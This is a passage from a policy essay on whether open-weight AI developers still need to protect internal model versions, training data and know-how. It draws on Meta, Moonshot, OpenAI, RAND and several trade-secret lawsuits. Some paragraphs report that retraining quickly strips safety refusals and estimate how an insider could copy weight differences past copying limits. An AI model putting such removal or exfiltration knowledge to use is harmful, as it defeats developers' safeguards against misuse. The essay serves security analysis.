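Meta's framework includes this kind of test. When Meta considers releasing a model's weights, or a service that lets customers retrain the model, it will train a version in specific dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Meta has to try retraining first because an open release lets attackers retrain the model, whereas for a closed model it considers attackers who can only send prompts.

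Preparing to publish a model can therefore create files more dangerous than the published one. A company that kept the same model closed would have less need to make them. In this respect, contrary to the argument from openness, a publisher that tests its models carefully has more to guard than a closed developer. Meta's framework calls for protecting weights, including those of models it releases, against theft and tampering by "internal and external threat actors".

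Testing can also give more people access. UK AISI rates audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights, because auditors who can only send prompts cannot measure what retraining would do. If the auditors hold the weights, the developer has to trust their security as well as its own. The developer can reduce this risk by letting auditors work on the developer's machines.

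### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

The other technique UK AISI rates most highly is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This may also leave a developer with two models, one trained on the material and one not.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during post-training. The company traced the rise to security-related content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts at each task.

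| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The last row shows that Moonshot trained and tested an unfiltered version. Maier does not say whether Moonshot kept it. The company would have reason to, for instance to compare it with later models. Even if Moonshot deleted it, staff with access to the removed data, the training code and enough chips could make another.

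The unfiltered version failed half as many tasks as the released one. Moonshot said it did not want its open release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The released version scored below DeepSeek's model, which anyone could already download, while the unfiltered one scored almost five points above it. A leak of the unfiltered version would have pushed those limits, which Moonshot had removed the data to avoid. However, five points is a small difference on a company's own test, and the released model is already very capable at this kind of work.

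Other evidence on filtering is mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between the resulting model and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A collaboration between UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford had more success, finding that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added after training, without much loss of general ability. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter matter, and that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or technical field. They doubt that it works as well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

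The better the filter works, the more a developer loses if an unfiltered version leaks, because that version contains knowledge that outsiders could not easily restore to the public one. If filtering has no effect, as apparently happened with gpt-oss, the two versions are about equally dangerous and a thief gains little by stealing the unfiltered one.

Some filtered models have no unfiltered version. If a company removes data from the first and longest stage of training, it can measure the effect exactly only by training the whole model twice. OpenAI avoided this by using o4-mini as a stand-in for the unfiltered version. Moonshot removed material from later stages, where a second version costs less to train. Smaller unfiltered models trained to test the filter cost even less and are less worth stealing.

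Filtering also produces a collection of the removed documents. Many of them may come from public websites, but someone with access to the collection would not have to search for them. Wallace and colleagues thought that training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had removed might increase its dangerous capabilities further. A crude filter would make the collection less useful, and according to Casper and colleagues, the filtering in one careful study still removed many harmless documents along with the harmful ones. A developer can protect the collection the same way as the unfiltered weights, or delete it and keep only the filter.

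### Whether outsiders can make the same versions

A defender of the argument could reply that all these versions become redundant once the weights are public, because anyone can download the model, remove its refusals and train it on whatever they like. On this view, an employee who stole a dangerous version would gain nothing that an outsider couldn't make.

Publishing a model's weights makes controls on staff access to its helpful-only variants almost unnecessary. UK AISI reported that it takes minutes and a few dozen examples to undo the safeguards that developers add after training. Casper and colleagues found thousands of altered models online with their safeguards removed, and concluded that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. Some models' safeguards block little to begin with. K3 attempted cyberattacks for the government testers with its safeguards in place, so a helpful-only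 K3 would have been hardly more useful for that purpose.

Versions with additional dangerous skills cost more to reproduce. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of a million dollars or more, plus expertise and infrastructure that few groups have. A government or large company could afford this, but a small group could not, and stealing the finished version would spare it the work. It is less clear how much the group would gain, because much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and making better use of web searches, and the cybersecurity training barely helped. For a model like gpt-oss, someone with much less money could reproduce most of the danger in the retrained version.

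Knowledge that a developer has successfully filtered out is harder to restore. Work by UK AISI and its partners suggests that restoring it would take far more retraining than removing refusals does. An outsider would also have to find suitable material and, for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need many chips. The reply is therefore strong for refusals, weaker for specially trained skills and weakest for filtered knowledge.

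Publication can even make it easier to take some of these versions out of the company. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills about 1.4 terabytes. Under RAND's suggested allowance of one gigabyte a month, one person would need more than a century to copy it out. But a retrained version may differ only slightly from the public file, and an insider might then need to take only the difference. If the difference were a hundredth of the size of the full model, one person could copy it out in 14 months. Limits on copying that suit a full model may therefore be too loose for its variants.

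The reply also holds only after the model is released. Before then, outsiders have no weights to retrain, so a leaked test version would give them both the model and its most dangerous skills. The developer makes and uses most of its test versions during this period.

The reply fails altogether if the tests lead the developer to cancel the release. OpenAI's test versions of gpt-oss were not very dangerous, which is part of why it published the model. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. If a company found this in its own tests and decided not to publish, it would still have a version that it had trained to be dangerous and knew was dangerous. Outsiders could not make a copy because the original model would not be public.

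The developer can guard such files more easily than its main models. Few employees need them, and usually only during the tests. The developer can keep them on isolated machines behind a monitored interface and delete them when the tests end. After that, however, nobody can recheck the results on which the developer based its decision. If it keeps the files for that reason, it needs to continue guarding them after the model is public.

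## Stronger models kept closed by developers that also publish weights

Some companies that publish weights also keep separate, stronger models closed. For these companies, premise 3, that the developer publishes the weights that matter, is false even when no release is pending. Meta was the best-known American publisher of weights until 2025, and within about a year its best models were closed.

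### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model of about two trillion weights, which it had used to help train the other two. Meta did not release Behemoth, so even the last Llama generation included a large model that outsiders could not download.

In a July 2025 essay on what he called personal superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg warned that such AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). A year earlier he had called open source necessary for a good future with AI. He had also defended publishing on commercial grounds, saying that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models and so would not lose revenue by giving them away, as a closed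 provider would. Press reports in 2025 then described plans for a closed successor to Llama.

Meta released that successor, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. The public could use it in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try it through an API. Fortune noted that this made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, scored 18.

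Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) suggests one possible reason for keeping the model's weights closed. Meta judged the model safe "given its deployment context" and credited the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons partly to system-level guardrails. Those guardrails are part of Meta's service, so a downloaded copy would not have included them.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company planned to open future versions of its models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the Muse family would include new open-source models.

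### Open and closed releases side by side

Meta began to keep that promise on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models for laptops. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta made them by distillation, training the smaller models to learn from the larger, closed Muse Spark. On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of American open models, and Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on offer.

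Work on an open model can require access to a closed one if the open model is distilled from it. The staff who made Glimmer probably had to run Muse Spark extensively to collect training data. They would not necessarily have needed the weight file, so a monitored interface might have been enough.

Meta took 66 days to publish the promised weights, and in that time it released two stronger closed models. The first, Muse Spark 1.3, came out on September 2. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights. Even customers could not use its best version, which was in limited preview for Meta's partners, according to a post by Artificial Analysis reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

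The second was Muse Wonder, which Meta launched on October 12 with a variant, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models. Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API or its coding tool, Muse Code, but Muse Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. On October 15, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

Meta turned towards closed models in 2025 but did not abandon open weights. In August it promised to open its best model, and apparently did, but by October that model was no longer its best. If Meta continues this way, it will always have a stronger model than the one it has just published.

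The commercial reason Zuckerberg gave for openness has also weakened. Meta now sells access to its models, and a competitor with a stolen copy of Muse Wonder could sell access to it too.

### How Muse Spark Open differs from Meta's closed models

Muse Spark Open is a large model, with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

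Meta gave the open version additional safety training. According to the model card, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), the training should make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the guardrails of a larger system. Meta still advises anyone who deploys the model to add guardrails.

Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the model, because Muse Spark Open came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and performed worse. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from the older Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it had promised in August. In that case, the safety training lowered the model's score on the Intelligence Index by only about one point.

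The larger difference is between generations. Meta reports that Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full use larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark 1.3. To see what this changed, it compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks similar to those it had focused on in post-training and on tasks it had not targeted. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Meta would have predicted from its score on the other tasks and the results for Muse Spark 1.3. If this holds generally, tests that resemble a developer's training tasks understate how much better the closed model is.

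Independent scores allow a comparison between the company's own models. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, so the older scores of 52 and 18 cannot be compared with the new ones. The new version combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. AutomationBench-AA is one of the knowledge-work tests.

| Meta model | Weights | Intelligence Index, version 5 | AutomationBench-AA |
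|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Closed | 44 | 68% |
| Muse Ember | Closed | 36 | 68% |
| Muse Spark Open | Public | At most 32 | 50% |

The figures for the closed models come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Muse Ember is a low-cost model that Meta had added by November 9. The limit of 32 for Muse Spark Open is an inference from the highest score among models with published weights when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the new index on October 27. It assumes that the firm had already tested Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open's AutomationBench-AA score appears in a comparison that Amazon (2026) took from an independently run leaderboard.

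Even Meta's cheap closed model therefore outscores its large open one on both measures. An employee who copied Muse Wonder would have a considerably better model than any whose weights Meta publishes.

Meta also keeps some commercial control over the published weights. According to Lambert, a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate licence, and products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse". If Meta enforces these terms, it does so against people who already have the weights, so the terms give it no reason to restrict which staff can read the weights.

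### Other developers with mixed policies

OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and the closed model GPT-5 two days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but the nine-point gap is larger than the average gap between the best open and closed models of 2026. OpenAI has continued to release stronger closed models, but a timeline of key open-weight models by Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, has no further OpenAI model in the year after gpt-oss.

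Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept the largest ones closed since at least September 2025. That month it released Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion weights, only through its API. A company's closed models are not always better than its open ones. Qwen3-Max scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, while an open Qwen model from two months earlier, with 235 billion weights, scores 145.8. The estimate for Qwen3-Max is very uncertain, so it may be the stronger model, but anyone who stole its weights would have taken a risk for little or no visible gain. Qwen 3.6 Plus, an API-only model from March 2026, scores 149.1. In November 2026 Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, also without publishing its weights.

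xAI has published old models after replacing them. When it released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, it had been selling the newer Grok 4 since July. Under such a policy the company does eventually publish its best model of a given year, but by then the model may be worth little, and its current one is still secret.

Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and published its scores before its weights. By December 1, Amazon was listing the model among those with open weights. Mistral has kept other models, such as Mistral Medium, closed for longer.

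All of these companies publish open-weight models. A rule that exempted "open-weight developers" from controls on staff access would therefore also exempt staff with access to the unpublished weights of GPT-6 and Muse Wonder. Exempting only specific published files would avoid this.

### Moonshot as a counterexample

Moonshot publishes the weights of its best model. Epoch AI's table lists Moonshot's earlier models Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 as open-weight, and the company has since published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, anyone could download the strongest model that Moonshot offered to customers. Premise 3 is true most of the time for Moonshot's finished products.

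It was false for the 12 days between the launch and the publication of the weights, when the weights were unusually valuable. On October 27, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 46, against 32 for the best models that anyone could then download. An insider who leaked the weights that week would have raised the top score among downloadable models by 14 points, slightly more than the 12 points that separated K3.1 Pro from the best closed model.

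Moonshot's case also shows that one company's release can reduce the value of another's secrets. The capability gap depends on the best model that anyone can download, whoever made it. Muse Wonder, which scored 44, was 12 points ahead of the published models before November 4 and two points behind K3.1 Pro afterward. By this measure, someone who wanted a good general model then had little reason to steal Muse Wonder, even though Meta had not published it.

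This supports the argument against controls, but a single average doesn't show differences between skills. Muse Wonder Full scored higher than any other model on one of the nine tests, a knowledge-work test called GDP.pdf, so a thief interested in that kind of work might still want it. Meta also could not have relied on Moonshot's release when it decided how to protect Muse Wonder, and Meta's next model may be ahead again.

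### Measuring the gap

The gap is larger for companies with the strongest closed models. Estimates range from about three to ten months, depending on the tests and how the researchers measure the gap.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the number of days between the public release of each major open-weight model and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one scale.

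Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, 64 days after Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, which replaced Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

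Epoch AI reports an average lag instead of one for each release. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The uncertainty for a single model can be as large as the gap. For example, Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 but gives a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

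Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete, with data from METR. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the measure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models are about 4.4 months behind. It also estimated that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so their advantage at any moment is

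2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can do tasks of 12 hours, the best open one can do tasks of about seven.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
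| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results on 17 tests. It found a much longer lag on tests whose questions are not public. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, or on very similar tasks. A model may then do well on the test without being equally good at new problems.

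Artificial Analysis saw the same pattern when it rebuilt its index and moved 60 percent of it to private questions or questions with unpublished answers. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version, while K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on the new one. On a set of difficult academic questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent, against 68 percent for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. However, K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests.

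Amazon's results for Ergo are another example. On DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, Amazon measured 77.9 percent for K3.1 Pro, 74.2 for Ergo and 71.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. On programming tasks taken from its own business and kept out of training data, the order was reversed, with Opus at 85.3 percent, Ergo at 65.4 and K3.1 Pro at 58.6. Amazon had an interest in making Ergo look good, so it had no reason to exaggerate Opus's 20-point lead over it.

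The harm a theft could do depends more on how far open models lag in dangerous skills than on their average lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A stolen closed model could therefore give a hacker a longer advantage than estimates of the average lag suggest.

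Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Such trends are hard to establish because old tests become too easy to separate the leading models, and new ones may favour some of them. To allow for this, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, set the best result of each period to 100 and scored the other models relative to it. It found that open models came close to the frontier in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. In 2023, Llama 2 had scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

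### Why the gap to internal models is larger

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. An insider may have access to a newer model that the company has not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a closed model existed inside the company for some time before its launch, then

internal lag = measured lag + time between internal use and launch

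With Raschka's figure of 93 days and an invented 45 days of internal use, open models would be 138 days behind.

Comparing only publicly available models can understate how far a developer's open model trails the models its staff can use. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, an outsider could have compared it with o3, which OpenAI already sold, and found a gap of 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index, where o3 scores 147.3. GPT-5, released two days later, was 9.2 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI must already have had GPT-5 on August 5, so the comparison with o3 would have missed nearly a third of the gap between the open model and one that OpenAI's staff could use.

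Other companies have stronger models in preparation for much longer than two days. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, six months before Muse Wonder, it said it was developing larger models. Some models in development are not yet better than the one on sale, and some never will be, but outsiders cannot test them to find out. Epoch AI's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind research system, the AI co-mathematician, without a score.

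Open developers also have better models than the ones they have published, but this does not narrow the gap between closed models and what a thief could download instead of stealing. Moonshot's unpublished checkpoints are no more available to a thief than OpenAI's.

The published estimates may, however, overstate the gap for a thief with little computing power. Artificial Analysis usually tests the leading models at their highest effort setting, at which they work longest on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at that setting and cost about $10 per task. At its lowest setting, it cost about $1 per task and scored 35, below K3.1 Pro's 46. Someone who stole Opus but could run it only at low effort might do better with K3.1 Pro, which is free to download.

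If a company weighs the cost of controls against their benefit, its decision can depend on whether it measures the lag from its public or its internal models. With the invented figures used earlier, limits on copying were worth their cost once a model was about 80 days ahead of anything public. The 64-day lead that Raschka measured on November 4 would not have justified them. If the company had an internal model another 30 days ahead, the lead would have been 94 days, enough to justify the limits.

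## Training data, post-training methods and know-how

Moonshot publishes the weights of each model soon after finishing it, but someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still cannot train a model like it. The weights contain very little information about how the company trained the model. A developer with no stronger unreleased model may therefore still have a lot that a departing employee could take to a competitor.

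### What a weight file leaves out

A developer needs at least five other things to produce a set of weights:

- The training data, along with the rules for choosing, cleaning and filtering it.
- The tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. A grader is a program, or another model, that scores each attempt. For a coding task, it might run the model's code against a set of hidden tests.
- The training code, which spreads the work over thousands of chips, and its settings, such as how far to shift the weights at each step.
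- The results of experiments that failed.
- What the staff know from experience, for instance how to rescue a training run that has become unstable.

A checkpoint kept inside the company usually contains more than the published file. It also stores the position in the training data and some running averages, often two extra numbers for every weight, so that training can resume after a crash. Developers normally remove these before release.

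The failed experiments can cost far more than the final run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model. RAND notes that this excluded earlier research and test runs, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware also served other purposes, so the experiments don't account for the whole difference.

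Suppose a laboratory tests 40 mixtures of training data at $500,000 each and finds one that works clearly better than the rest. The proportions of that mixture would fit on an index card. A competitor who stole them could confirm the result with one test and save $19.5 million.

### How much outsiders can recover

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, so a new method that changes the architecture is no longer secret once the model is released. Methods that affect only training are harder to detect. RAND gives the example of a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature.

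Most of the training data cannot be recovered from the weights, because the file is too small to contain it. The 5.9 trillion tokens used to pre-train Olmo 3 would take up roughly 24 terabytes as plain text, while the 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, less than a three-hundredth as much. Models memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in the data, and users can sometimes get a model to repeat them. But this recovers only fragments, which do not show which documents the developer rejected.

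Outsiders cannot recover the reinforcement-learning tasks and graders from the weights, but they can copy much of what the tasks achieved by distilling the published model, which means training their own model on its answers. This makes the secrets behind a published model less valuable, although distillation is less help to a competitor who wants to build a better model.

How much remains secret also depends on what else the developer publishes. At a fully open project such as Ai2's OLMo, an insider could take little that isn't already public, beyond work in progress and personal experience. DeepSeek describes its methods in detailed technical reports but does not publish its training data.

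xAI has fought to disclose less. A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block it, arguing that it would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March the court refused to block the law while the case continues. As Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported, the judge thought xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company had an interest in exaggerating the value of its data, but it clearly did not think that publishing the weights of Grok 2.5 had made such information worthless.

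### RAND's study of know-how

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, examines how developers could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It covers methods of selecting data but excludes the datasets themselves. RAND's 2024 report dealt with weights, so neither report is mainly about a company's collection of training documents.

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely at times that suited them. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker and how well defences would work. RAND compared the two sets of judgements to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict. It also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature and asked for comments on the draft.

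The study lists 44 ways an attacker could get the information, in nine categories. RAND had already identified 38 of them as threats to model weights. The six new ones include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and learning secrets from former employees.

Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is in more places and can take up very little space. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are also in code on laptops, documents, messages and people's heads. A ten-page training recipe might take up 50 kilobytes, so RAND's suggested allowance of one gigabyte a month would let out 20,000 such recipes.

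RAND found no strong relationship between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism, which is central to most current language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use either, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

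With those resources, stolen methods can be worth more than a stolen model, because they help with every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

If progress continued at that rate, a competitor who obtained and could apply a year's worth of unpublished improvements would need about a third as much computing power to match a given model.

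The experts were most worried about human intelligence, which includes bribing employees, placing a spy among job applicants and coaxing information out of staff. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Most of the 20 experts were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. Because these are judgements rather than counts of actual leaks, they support the view that staff are a leading route for leaks but do not show how often this happens.

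RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same classes of attacker as its levels for weights.

| Level | Some measures added for know-how |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on networks and important computers |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreements; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff; no personal devices for AI research |
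| ISL4 | Two people present for access to the most sensitive methods; strict policies on foreign travel; mandatory holidays, so that colleagues may notice anything odd |
| ISL5 | No remote work on protected methods; nobody in more than one of the top compartments; living quarters on site |

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL3 the measures start to hinder research, and at the top two levels they would change how the whole company works. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection justified them.

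### Whether weight security should come first

RAND builds its ISL levels on top of its SL levels for weights, so a company at ISL3 is supposed to have the SL3 protections already. One reason is that someone with access to the weights can learn some of the methods behind them. Another is that many basic measures, such as strong passwords, encryption and access management, protect both weights and methods.

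The first reason doesn't apply to a published file, because anyone can already study it. It still applies to the next model, but only until release. The second reason holds, but those measures are general computer security, which a developer would want even if it had never trained a model. That leaves the parts of RAND's framework designed for large secret files, such as caps on how many people may copy the weights. Applying those caps to a published model would not protect its developer's know-how.

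An open-weight developer could sensibly reverse RAND's order by first deciding how well to protect its methods and data, then adding protection for any weights that are still secret. RAND's advice partly allows for this. It asks for an "appropriate" level of weight security, which could be very low for a published model, and accepts that a company may choose different levels for weights and know-how. But RAND's example is a company that protects its weights more strongly than its methods, while a developer like DeepSeek would have reason to do the opposite.

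### xAI's suit against a former engineer

In August 2025, the month it published the weights of Grok 2.5, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of stealing trade secrets. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint alleged that Li left three days after selling about $7 million of company stock, and that he later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to conceal the theft.

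On September 2, Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. His lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue an order but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order let Li object on those grounds. Lin found the evidence strong enough for temporary restrictions, which require much less proof than a finding of theft at trial.

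OpenAI withdrew its job offer, but xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged Li and other departing employees to take secrets. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. On June 15 she dismissed the new version "with prejudice", which means xAI cannot file the same claims again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported that in the new complaint, xAI had treated "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets.

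The dismissal did not settle the separate suit against Li. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* noted in February 2026 that the FBI had also been investigating him. Neither his alleged theft nor his alleged confession, which is known from xAI's account, has been proved.

According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an account of the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI told the court that it gave only a small group access to the code of its Grok models, limited transfers out of the company and watched for unusual downloads. xAI had a legal reason to say so, because US law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that dropped all controls on its code because its weights were public could lose that protection. If xAI's account is true, however, its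 controls did not stop Li, an engineer, from uploading everything.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for preventing such leaks. Beck Reed Riden points out that an outsider can hardly tell whether a stolen method influenced a rival's model. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, a court inferred copying partly because the rival demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left the other company. AI companies release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weaker evidence of copying.

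Prosecutors have proved that an insider stole trade secrets from Google, which publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. In August 2026 a judge upheld the former engineer's conviction for the theft but threw out the espionage charges. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The engineer is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

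A more recent accusation, still unproved, concerns spoken information. Prosecutors say a former OpenAI engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Restricting access to files would not prevent such recording.

xAI, Google and OpenAI all keep stronger models closed, so their secrecy may mainly protect those models. DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open weights, would be a better test.

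### DeepSeek's reported travel restrictions

In March 2025, news outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, reportedly held the passports to prevent leaks of trade secrets or even state secrets. Firstpost traced the claim to an article in The Information and to three unnamed sources. It was unclear whether the company or the Chinese authorities had imposed the restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

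More reports followed in May 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* said senior researchers at several private companies were being asked to give their passports to their employers. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* named Alibaba, another publisher of open weights, and said some staff would need official approval to leave the country. Both articles summarise the same Bloomberg report, which also relied on unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other. The Next Web dates the controls at DeepSeek to 2026, a year after the first reports.

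The reported travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff are plausible but unproved, and their purpose is uncertain. If the reports are right, someone thought the staff knew things worth protecting even though the company publishes its model weights. In RAND's scheme, strict travel policies first appear at ISL4, the level meant to withstand leading state-sponsored groups. But the aim may also have been to stop researchers from taking jobs abroad, and if the government imposed the restrictions, they show little about what DeepSeek itself wanted.

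### Controls on staff and controls on weights

A defender of the argument could accept all of this and reply that secret training data is a reason to guard the data, not the weights. The defender could add that Li allegedly took source code, and that a passport restriction does not stop anyone from copying a file.

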